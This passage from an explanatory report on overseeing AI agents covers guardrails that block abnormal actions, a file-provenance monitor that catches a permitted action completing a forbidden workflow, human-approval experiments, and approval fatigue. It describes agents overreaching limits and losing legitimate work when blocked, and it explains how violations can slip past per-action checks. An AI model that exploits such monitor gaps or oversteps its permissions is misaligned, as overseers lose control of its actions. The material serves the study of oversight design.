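Blocking is the most dependable way to prevent a particular action if the alarm comes before the action runs. However, an agent may abandon legitimate work along with the blocked step. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports 129 coding-agent runs in which its guardrails prevented an abnormal action, and 100 of these lost no legitimate work. In total, 55 runs lost some legitimate work, including runs where there was nothing to prevent.

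A gate can also work without a probe. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records which files an agent made from which others. In the paper's example, an agent may send an auditor only summary totals, but the attachment it wants to send was made from raw invoices. The request looks harmless, and only the file's history reveals the violation. Blocking such actions reduced completed violations from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and interfered only slightly with harmless work. The method needs an explicit rule to check against. It could protect the safety log if the employer had forbidden agents to overwrite inspection dates, but it couldn't detect on its own that a correction was dishonest.

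### Asking a person

A reviewer who sees the right evidence can distinguish an honest correction from a false one. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. When shown the user's original restriction and a full log of the run, they approved 32.5%. A display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect lowered this to 24.2%, although the improvement over the log could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, each display led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30.

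The better displays took longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the linked display and 16 with the ordinary prompt. At a 1% false alarm rate, the imaginary service would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, which would take about nine hours to review at 33 seconds each. Reviewers would also see about 67 false alarms for each of the 15 attacks caught a day, whereas half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe.

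People may become less careful under those conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both describe approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe than sending only the most suspicious ones. Even in the short experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, depending on the permission system.

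Most approval prompts go to the person using the agent. This makes sense when an attacker has planted an instruction in an email, because the user is the victim. In the safety-log example, the user is falsifying the record and would approve every step. The alarm would have to go to someone else, such as the manager responsible for inspections, who could ask to see the certificate.
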